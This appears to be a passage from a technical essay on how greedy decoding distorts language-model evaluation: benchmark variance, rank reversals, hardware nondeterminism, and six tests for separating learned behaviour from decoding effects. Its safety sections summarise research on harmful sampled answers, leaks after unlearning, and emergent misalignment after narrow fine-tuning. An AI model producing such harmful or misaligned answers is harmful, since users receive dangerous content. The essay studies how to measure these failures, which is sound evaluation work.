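In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims against greedy testing. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution, and that treating one reproducible answer as its behaviour hides its uncertainty, abilities and risks. They distinguish three kinds of stability: identical output on every run, stable frequencies over many runs, and answers that keep the same meaning. They accept that identical output is useful for debugging and audits, but think evaluators should care more about the other two. They also say that greedy safety tests create an "illusion of robustness" that gets worse as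 models become more capable.

The mathematical part of the argument is sound. If the greedy answer to a request is safe, a greedy test records zero risk, however likely the model is to give harmful answers when sampled. In one example, chosen to illustrate the point, the greedy answer was safe but 3 of 16 sampled answers to the same request were harmful.

To test the wider claim, Joshi and colleagues compare one greedy answer with eight samples at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. They count a request as a failure if any of the eight samples is harmful. The last column gives what they call the illusion index, which is the gap between the two failure rates divided by the eight-sample rate.

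| Model | Greedy answer harmful | Any of eight harmful | Gap | Illusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

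This comparison changes both the number of attempts and the decoding method, so the gap could exist even if sampling made harmful answers no more common. For Llama, 26 requests in 100 got a safe greedy answer and at least one harmful sample. If each of those got exactly one harmful sample in eight, they would add about 3 percentage points to the share of sampled answers that were harmful. If the six requests with harmful greedy answers got harmful samples about half the time, they would add another 3 points. The total would then be about 6%, the same as under greedy decoding.

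The claim about capable models depends on which index is used. From Mistral-7B down the table, the gap stays between 25 and 27 points, and the index rises because the greedy rate falls. The models at the bottom of the table are also the safest when measured with eight samples.

It is also unclear how much of the data comes from real measurements. The table's caption introduces its main finding with "In our simulations", and the safety section doesn't say how many prompts the researchers used. In every row, the eight-sample rate exactly equals the share of requests that failed under greedy decoding plus the share that failed only when sampled. This can happen only if every request with a harmful greedy answer also got at least one harmful sample, which is unlikely in real data for all seven models. The paper makes a good case for repeated sampling, but its experiments are weak evidence of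 how much risk greedy tests miss.

### Information a model was trained to forget

Greedy tests can also mislead in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information, such as private data, from a trained model. Scholten and colleagues report that greedy tests wrongly indicated success, and that ordinary sampling recovered information after every leading method they examined. Even a low rate of leaks per answer matters, because revealing a password once can do as much damage as revealing it often.

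*Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning still use greedy decoding, which can miss leaks. In one example, sampling the first token of the sensitive information made the model much more confident about the tokens that followed. Unlearning may have lowered the first token's probability enough for greedy decoding to avoid it, while leaving the rest of the information almost intact.

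As one remedy, Scholten and colleagues propose training the model to be more certain of its answers to questions about the removed information, so that samples vary less. *Leak@k* objects that good unlearning should keep the answers varied while making sure that none contain the information.

### Why studies of emergent misalignment sample at temperature one

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it with models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Often only a few percent of answers are harmful or hostile, so a study that took one greedy answer to each of a few questions could easily find none.

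*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses eight open-ended questions from that research and samples 100 answers to each at temperature one. A model that gives misaligned answers 3% of the time would produce about 24 among the 800. Greedy decoding would give only one answer per question, so the measured rate could only be 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on. If each question had a 3% chance of a misaligned answer, the measured rate would most likely be 0%, and repeating the test would only produce the same answers.

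Other studies use more questions with fewer answers each. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes one answer at temperature one to each of 72 questions. It calls a version of the model dangerous if more than 6% of the scorable answers are misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 are scorable. This design covers more situations and needs little enough computation to repeat during training, but it is imprecise. A model whose true rate of misaligned answers is 8% would stay below the threshold about 31% of the time.

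Some fine-tuned models misbehave much more often. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They drew eight untruncated samples at temperature one for each of 168 unrelated prompts. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the training data.

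At rates this high, greedy decoding could overestimate or underestimate how often a model misbehaves. It might show almost no misaligned answers if every prompt had a 30% chance of one, but it would give about the right rate if the model nearly always misbehaved on 30% of the prompts and never on the others. Averages from sampling can't distinguish these cases, so a direct comparison would need both greedy answers and repeated samples for the same prompts.

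Haseeb and Tahir also measured misalignment without sampling, by comparing the average log-probability per token that each model gave to a prepared good answer and a prepared bad one. On nine test prompts, the two values were nearly equal on average for all three models. This method can detect a shift towards bad answers even when the model rarely writes one, but it covers only the prepared texts. They note that it doesn't directly estimate how often the model will misbehave.

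Even with many samples, a rate of a few percent is hard to interpret because it depends on how the answers are scored. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judge models and scoring rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Studies also use different cutoffs. *Inoculation Prompting* counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 out of 100 for alignment, while Haseeb and Tahir require a score below 30.

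Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and one of toilet-related themes. The judge still rated 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on the first dataset, and 4.5% after training on the second. A similar rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples could therefore come partly from the judge, or from unusual training data in general.

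## Comparing two models on one answer per question

Most benchmarks rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly. Scoring one greedy answer per question takes the least computation. But as the coin flips showed, a greedy answer doesn't reveal how much probability the model gave it, so the ranking of two models can reverse when the evaluator samples their answers instead. Greedy scores can also change from one computer to another, and the developers of many leading models no longer allow a temperature of zero.

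### Where the noise goes at temperature zero

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. The benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and a sampled model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an endless supply of similar ones. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the score is

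Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n

Here n is the number of questions and x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and the second measures how much its result on a single question varies between attempts.

Greedy decoding sets the second term to zero, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise, because the noise may move into the first term, where sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

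His first example is a set of true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At temperature one,

Var(x) = ∫₀¹ (x − 1/2)² dx = 1/12

E[x(1 − x)] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

At temperature zero, every x above one half becomes 1 and every x below it becomes 0. The model now gets the same half of the questions right every time and the rest wrong, so Var(x) rises to 1/4, three times its previous value.

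One sampled answer per question also has a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so greedy decoding is no more precise than sampling when each question gets one answer. Averaging doesn't help with greedy decoding, because a second answer repeats the first. Averaging K sampled answers per question reduces the second term of the variance to 1/(6K). The last column gives the resulting standard error for a benchmark of 240 questions.

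| Answers per question | Variance per question | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, any number | 0.250 | 3.2 points |
| 1 sampled | 0.250 | 3.2 points |
| 2 sampled | 0.167 | 2.6 points |
| 4 sampled | 0.125 | 2.3 points |
| 6 sampled | 0.111 | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 1.9 points |

The first two rows tie because a result that is always 0 or 1 and averages μ has a variance of μ(1 − μ), however it was produced. So with one answer per question, greedy decoding can change the variance only by changing the average.

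In Miller's second example, greedy decoding does change the average. Suppose x, the chance of a correct answer at temperature one, is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. The average score at temperature one is 2/3, but x is above one half for three quarters of the questions, so the greedy score is 3/4. Greedy decoding also raises the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16 (0.19). This is slightly less than the total variance with one sampled answer per question, 2/9 (0.22), but averaging two sampled answers per question lowers the total to 0.13 and keeps the average at 2/3.

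Greedy decoding is easier to justify when a benchmark's questions are the only ones that matter. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Differences in difficulty between the questions are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and a reproducible greedy run gives the exact greedy score. Most benchmarks, however, represent a larger set of questions that users might ask.

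When the answer is a single token, evaluators can avoid the trade-off by scoring each question with the probability the model gives to the right token, as Miller recommends. This method is as precise as unlimited sampling and needs only one run of the network per question, but it doesn't work if the model has to write out its reasoning first.

### Two models that swap places

Miller's examples involve one model. With two models, the same rounding of probabilities to 0 or 1 can reverse the order. Suppose model A answers every true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.55. Model B does so with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest, which averages 67.5%. At temperature zero, A gets every question right and B gets half of them right. The temperature formula gives the scores in between:

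| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

Model A scores higher below a temperature of about 0.29 and model B scores higher above it, though neither model's learned distribution changes. A slightly favours the right answer on every question, so greedy decoding gives it a perfect score. B slightly favours the wrong answer on half the questions, so it gets no credit for those under greedy decoding.

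The score at temperature one estimates how likely a user is to get a right answer by asking once at that setting. It is the relevant score for a product that samples its answers, and B is the better choice for such a product. The greedy score is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. It is the relevant score for a system that will run at temperature zero, such as a classifier that outputs one label.

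For one-token answers, the majority-vote score approaches the greedy score as the number of samples grows, but it can do so slowly. With five samples per question, B still leads A by 70% to 59%, and A doesn't move ahead until there are 19 samples. For longer answers, greedy decoding and a majority vote can disagree no matter how many samples there are, as in the earlier maths example with one wrong solution and eight correct ones.

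Neither score is enough to compare two models if a program can check the answers. In one of Wang's examples, the first model is right 10% of the time on every question, while the second is always right on half the questions and never on the other half. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But with a reliable checker, an evaluator can keep sampling the first model until it answers every question correctly, while more samples will never get the second past 50%.

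Whether a test detects a small difference between two models can depend on how their answers are chosen and how many are sampled. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 true-or-false questions. With enough samples per question, the second is significantly better. If each model gives its most likely answer, both score 100%. With one sampled answer per question, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 1-point difference.

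### Rank changes in published results

In Karan and Du's HumanEval results, described earlier, two models changed order between ordinary sampling and a low but nonzero temperature. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct trailed Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 11.6 points with ordinary sampling but led by 7.3 at the low temperature. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so with one answer per problem, a gap must be about 10 points to be significant in a simple test. Only Qwen's lead is that large, so the results are stronger evidence that the gap changed a lot than that the order changed.

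Comparisons of reasoning models also call for caution. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models on three maths benchmarks. Accuracy shifted by up to 15 percentage points, and by up to 8 when they varied the top-p threshold instead. In their standardised tests on the 2024 AIME, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and nine further-trained versions of it scored between 24.4% and 37.0%. Changing the temperature could therefore shift a model's score by as much as the 12.6-point gap between the best and worst of these ten.

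Yet published scores come from very different settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the settings that developers had used for their AIME 2024 results, including these:

| Model | Temperature | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | 0.6 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 4 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who uses these reports to rank LIMO against a distilled DeepSeek model is comparing one greedy run with the average of 64 sampled runs. Higher temperatures generally improved accuracy in the nine models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, while Song and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary assistants on short programs. Testing both kinds of model with greedy decoding may therefore put reasoning models at a disadvantage.

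Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend comparing models with each set to its own best temperature. This is fair to models designed for different settings, but it compares them in their most favourable conditions instead of the ones users will have. An evaluator who uses the test questions to pick the temperature will also overestimate the score, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck.

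### Why greedy scores differ between computers

Greedy scores are not fully repeatable on most servers, even though repeatability is their main attraction. The cause is the rounding error described earlier, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total stays at 1.

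Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changing order of addition to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. To save time, the software divides long sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user's greedy answer can depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between requests. For ordinary text generation, the paper rejects the common explanation that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and add up the results as they arrive. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

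Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

That split depends on how often the server's batch sizes pushed the rounding error one way or the other, so it does not estimate the model's probabilities for the two phrases. A model that gave both phrases almost exactly the same probability could split 992 to 8 in greedy runs, or 1,000 to 0, and still produce each about half the time at temperature one. Repeating a greedy test on a busy server therefore can't replace sampling.

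Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach. The approach guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software.

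Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, bfloat16 | MATH-500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
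| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The AIME figures are larger partly because that exam has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The first model's 9.15 points is about the standard deviation expected if it had an independent 50% chance of answering each problem correctly. Its greedy AIME score was therefore about as noisy as a single sampled run. If two laboratories each tested it once on different setups, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

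The two reasoning models, the first two in the table, also varied much more in the length of their answers to the same problem. On AIME in bfloat16, the standard deviation averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 100 to 200 for the ordinary assistants. Some of this difference arises because Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the assistants only 2,048. Long answers also have more points where two tokens are nearly tied and a rounding error can change which one is chosen.

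In one such tie, a solution could continue with "know" or "have". On one setup, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one step between neighbouring bfloat16 values in the range from 16 to 32. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, a logit gap of almost zero. A single rounding step was enough to change the word and all the text after it.

Greater precision makes such flips rarer. In bfloat16, more than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH-500 differed between setups, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. But full 32-bit computation roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits and convert each part to 32 bits just before using it. This needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. A later method, in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*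 (2026), adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches but still doesn't guarantee identical output.

Yuan and colleagues also report that rounding makes averages of sampled runs less stable, but the evidence for this is weak. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME was averaged over 16 runs, it varied across six setups with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in bfloat16 and 1.2 with 32-bit numbers. Over 64 runs, the more precise format varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points compared with 0.4 in bfloat16. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that single sampled runs of the same model on the same exam vary with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Sampling noise alone would therefore give the averages a standard deviation of about 1.6 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64.

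Sampling noise may also explain part of the hardware differences that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. One model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 6 points across five computing clusters, and another's by up to 8. If each average came from ten runs, as elsewhere in their study, sampling noise would typically spread five averages over 4 or 5 points even on identical machines.

### How many answers a comparison needs

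Wang measured what he calls prediction noise (the variation between a model's answers to one question) and data noise (the variation that comes from the choice of questions) on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On CRUXEval, a test of whether models can work out what short programs do, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, so the lower temperature didn't make one-answer comparisons more reliable. Prediction noise was higher at 0.8 and data noise was higher at 0.2, as we would expect from Miller's argument.

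Evaluators can reduce data noise by comparing two models question by question, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance, since it needs no extra answers. What remains is mostly prediction noise if the models are similar, and averaging several answers reduces that too. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval when the models solve about half the problems:

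| Method of comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Overall scores, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, one answer each | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Greedy decoding can exaggerate a small difference between two models. If two nearly identical models give the right answer to a true-or-false question probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their expected scores differ by only 0.02 when answers are sampled. With greedy decoding, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0, however many times the question is repeated. This difference may average out over many questions, but that requires new questions, which are usually harder to obtain than new answers.

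Wang found that when two models each answer every question once, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. As a quick check, with 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a gap smaller than about 4.3 points could easily be chance. This uncertainty remains under greedy decoding. If one model always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another always answers 52, their scores on those questions will never change, but another 100 questions might well reverse the order.

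Miller's rule is to keep adding answers to each question until prediction noise is much smaller than data noise, since further answers then make little difference. On MATH-500, Wang found that the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part in problem-by-problem comparisons, so it takes at least four answers per problem to make the two equal. For two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, the data part was only about a sixth of the prediction part, so it would take about 36 answers per problem just to make them equal.

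Small exams need more runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and recommend at least ten runs on a test the size of AIME. They describe the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points, but 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs, because independent sampling on 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are all below 9. If the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9 points from sampling, and the average of 64 runs has a standard error of 0.8.

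That was enough to undo several reported improvements. The Open-RS models, further-trained versions of the small distilled DeepSeek model, were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on maths tests. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three versions and 28.7% for the original, with no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0% and also improved on other tests.

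More runs don't make up for having few questions. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 52.3% on the 2024 AIME and 39.0% on the 2025 exam, with ten runs on each. The 2025 problems may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones during training. Thousands more runs on the 2024 exam would only have given a more precise estimate of the model's average on that exam.

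### Models without a temperature setting

Evaluators increasingly can't choose greedy decoding. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 says that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. It adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't include a return of these settings among the changes since Opus 5. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same temperature restriction as for Claude Fable 5, and allows top-p only if it is 0.99 or left unset.

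OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A greedy score for one of the first three would therefore describe the model without its reasoning, and comparing it with a sampled score for Astra would change both the decoding method and the use of reasoning.

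The same guide tells developers to stop requesting token log-probabilities when reasoning is on. This rules out Miller's other way of removing prediction noise, which is to score the probability of the right token. The remaining option for these models is repeated sampling, which takes more compute as the number of answers grows.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, ignores the temperature setting. Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing directions that a model receives before the user's request. Such rules can narrow the range of answers by changing the model's probabilities, but they don't make the decoder pick the most likely token each time, so the resulting score can't replace a greedy score.

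The service used to reach a model can also affect how its output is decoded. Anthropic returns an error when an evaluator requests a temperature of zero from its recent Opus models, so the evaluator knows the setting was not applied. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, drops the setting for Claude Sonnet 5 without warning, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. As with the Gemini Flash models, an evaluator who compares Sonnet 5 with an older model through OpenRouter may mistake a sampled score for a greedy one.

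These changes make older greedy scores a poor baseline for new models. In the example with models A and B, suppose A is an older model with a published greedy score of 100% and B is its successor, which runs only at temperature one. A would lead the published comparison by 100% to 67.5%, even though B gives right answers more often when both run at temperature one. The size of the error varies a lot in practice. Greedy decoding raised HumanEval scores considerably for the older assistants that Song and colleagues tested, but it made no clear difference for the two stronger Gemini 3 models in Gao and colleagues' tests.

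The fairest remedy is to rerun the older model at temperature one, with as many answers per question as the new one. Evaluators can do this for any model whose weights are public, but a company may have withdrawn an older commercial model. In that case, they can only compare the accuracy of the old model's greedy answers with the accuracy of the new model's sampled ones, and a correction based on other models would be a guess.

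For the new models, an average over sampled answers is also closer to what users experience, since users can't choose temperature zero either. But default settings differ between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high reasoning effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, although Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more at the same effort level. An evaluator who leaves every setting at its default will therefore compare the two models at different effort levels. Benchmark scores now need to be reported with the effort level as well as the number of answers per question.

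## How to test whether an output reflects the model or the decoding

Suppose someone asks an assistant to recommend one US city for a first visit, and at temperature zero it answers "Try Chicago" every time. The model may give Chicago a much higher probability than any other city, or greedy decoding may have turned a slightly higher probability into a constant answer. Six tests help distinguish these cases. Suppose also that the assistant is a small model with public weights, trained on a larger model's answers, so an evaluator can run all six.

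### 1. Sample at temperature one

The evaluator asks the question 200 times at temperature one, without truncation, and 60 of the answers name Chicago. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 37%. The model therefore learned to give Chicago as a common answer, and decoding at temperature zero made it the constant answer. If 196 answers had named Chicago, the interval would be 95% to 99%, and the constant answer would be close to what the model learned. The cause of the constancy would then be the training data or an error in learning.

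Generating two hundred short answers takes little compute. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many answers, which is a lot of compute when a model reasons at length before each one.

The test can fail if the software truncates the distribution without the evaluator noticing. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't accept a temperature and a top-p value in the same request, so anyone who sets the temperature has to use the default top-p. Even a top-p of 0.99 can remove up to 1% of the probability at each token, which over 100 tokens could exclude as much as 63% of what the model would otherwise write.

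### 2. Vary the temperature

The evaluator then repeats the sampling at lower temperatures.

| Temperature | Answers naming Chicago |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 98% |
| 0 | 100% |

Even at a temperature of 0.1, nearly a third of the answers name another city. When a behaviour is constant only this close to zero, it suggests that the top tokens were nearly tied somewhere in the text, and that the decoding rule or a rounding error decided between them. A real preference fades slowly as the temperature rises. For example, if the model chose between two cities with a single token and gave Chicago a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, Chicago would still make up 99% of answers at 0.5.

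With 200 answers at each setting, the sweep takes about five times as much computation as the first test. When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can skip the sampling and calculate the whole curve from one set of probabilities. The sweep doesn't show where in the text the near tie is. Its results are also hard to interpret at high temperatures, where nonsense tokens dominate, and at low ones if the model starts to loop.

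### 3. Read the probabilities where the text could branch

To find the tie, the evaluator checks the token probabilities along the greedy answer. After "Try", Chicago has 50% and the next most likely token has 22%. With that lead, the model would almost always choose Chicago at a temperature of 0.1, so this step can't explain the table above. The tie is one word earlier, at the start of the answer.

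| Opening | Probability | Chicago follows | New York follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try" | 52% | 50% | 25% |
| "I'd go to" | 48% | 8% | 67% |

Greedy decoding takes "Try", which leads to Chicago, so a choice between two ways of starting a sentence also determined the city. The logit gap is only 0.08, so rounding may have determined the opening. If a run with 32-bit numbers also starts with "Try", rounding probably wasn't the cause.

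Longer answers can branch in many more places. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) use the term "forking token" for a token that redirects the rest of the answer. They found many in GPT-3.5's output, some of them spaces and punctuation marks. On one factual question, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of the greedy text, when the probability shifted almost entirely to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Checking the probabilities only at the final name would have shown near certainty, because the earlier text had already determined which name would follow.

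One method stops at each token of the greedy answer, tries every reasonably likely alternative, samples a batch of continuations from each and counts the final answers, weighted by probability. This takes a lot of compute. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, or about 9 million tokens per question for each model. The noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, so most of the tokens go towards making the estimates more precise.

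Checking fewer positions saves money but can miss the fork. With 30 continuations per position, the average error near forks was 0.07 when the researchers checked every fourth token and 0.16 when they checked every sixteenth. On this scale, 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Pooling counts from neighbouring positions worked better. It made five continuations about as informative as 25, though it didn't help at the largest forks.

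Token probabilities can also mislead if the evaluator looks at the wrong tokens. Comparing only "Chicago" and "New" assumes the next token will be one of them, but the model may be about to write "the" or ignore the requested format. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore checks how much of the total probability falls on the compared options. In its tests of how much models believed in invented entities, token probabilities overstated belief in fictional ones, and sampling showed sharper differences between entities.

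### 4. Group the answers by meaning

In the 200 samples, "Chicago" is the most common wording, with 60 answers. But "New York City" (50), "New York" (30) and "NYC" (10) total 90 answers, or 45%, so the model recommends New York more often than Chicago. The greedy answer, Chicago, is therefore not the model's most common recommendation, which is strong evidence that it reflects the decoding. If the evaluator had counted each wording separately, they would have concluded that the greedy answer reflects the model.

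Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do this grouping in two stages. A program or a second language model first reduces each response to a short answer, and for questions outside mathematics a language model then judges which short answers mean the same. The probability of a group k for a prompt x is the sum over all the texts z in it:

P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with meaning k

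Grouping adds at least one model call per answer unless a simple program can extract the answers. It fails when it is unclear which answers belong together. For example, the evaluator must decide whether "Brooklyn" counts as New York, and that choice changes the percentage. A judge model can also merge answers that differ, which makes the tested model look more certain than it is.

### 5. Reword the prompt

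Suppose the evaluator now asks, "Which US city should I see first?", and this wording lowers the probability of opening with "Try" from 52% to 47% but changes nothing else. The greedy answer switches from Chicago to New York, while Chicago's share of the samples falls only from 30% to 28%. If the greedy answer changes while the sampled shares barely move, that confirms that a near tie produced the greedy answer.

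If Chicago's share had jumped to 80% instead, the cause would be the learned distribution, not the decoder. That distribution would depend on the prompt's wording, so a result from one prompt would be weak evidence of the model's preferences among cities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that models give different probabilities to questions as similar as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

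Each rewording needs its own samples, so ten versions need ten times as many as one. A rewording may also change the question slightly, in which case the answers should change. A shift is easier to judge when compared with another difference, such as the one between two models. In tests with 300 airports, Huang and colleagues measured shifts in the stated probabilities on a scale where zero means identical distributions. Changing details of the prompt produced shifts of 0.13 to 0.33, while switching between Llama models of different sizes produced shifts of 0.36 to 0.50.

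### 6. Compare with the training data or the teacher

The five tests so far can separate the learned distribution from the effects of decoding and rounding, but they can't show whether the 30% probability the model learned for Chicago is correct. To check that, the evaluator has to know what the model was trained to imitate.

The student was trained on the output of a larger model, the teacher, so the evaluator asks the teacher the same question 200 times, with the settings that produced the training examples. If 52 answers name Chicago, the teacher's 26% is within sampling noise of the student's 30%, and the preference probably came from the teacher. If only 10 do, the preference is an error in the student's learning. Researchers also compared students with their teachers to trace the loops of small reasoning models to imperfect learning.

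Sampling the teacher takes little compute, but access to it may be hard to get. The result will also be wrong if the developers filtered the teacher's answers before training, so the original training examples are better evidence when they are available. For a base model, the evaluator would count which cities follow similar sentences in the pretraining corpus. But few developers publish their corpus, and because the exact prompt will rarely occur in it, the evaluator has to decide which sentences are similar enough. A model trained on rewards has no frequencies to match. Comparing it with its base model shows which stage of training introduced a preference, but not whether the preference is a mistake.

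### When the interface hides the probabilities

Developers of many commercial models fix the temperature, hide the token probabilities, and usually keep the training data secret, which rules out half of these tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 also returns an error if a request supplies the beginning of the reply, so an evaluator can't sample continuations from the middle of an answer.

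The evaluator can still sample repeatedly, group the answers and reword the question. This would show that the assistant recommends New York 45% of the time and Chicago 30%, and how much these rates depend on the question's wording. It wouldn't reveal the near tie at the start of the answer or distinguish an error in learning from an accurately learned preference. If the service truncates the distribution, the evaluator can't measure how much it removes.

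### Noise that harms sampling

Temperature-one samples have defects of their own. A small amount of uniform noise, such as empty translations, can ruin the mode and leave samples almost untouched. Yoshida and colleagues give an example of the reverse. Imagine a corpus of good 100-word stories in which every word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would make ten errors per story on average when sampled at temperature one. Only about one sample in 38,000 would have none, since 0.9^100 is about 0.000027. (The paper's figure of 10^-100 is the chance of misspelling every word.)

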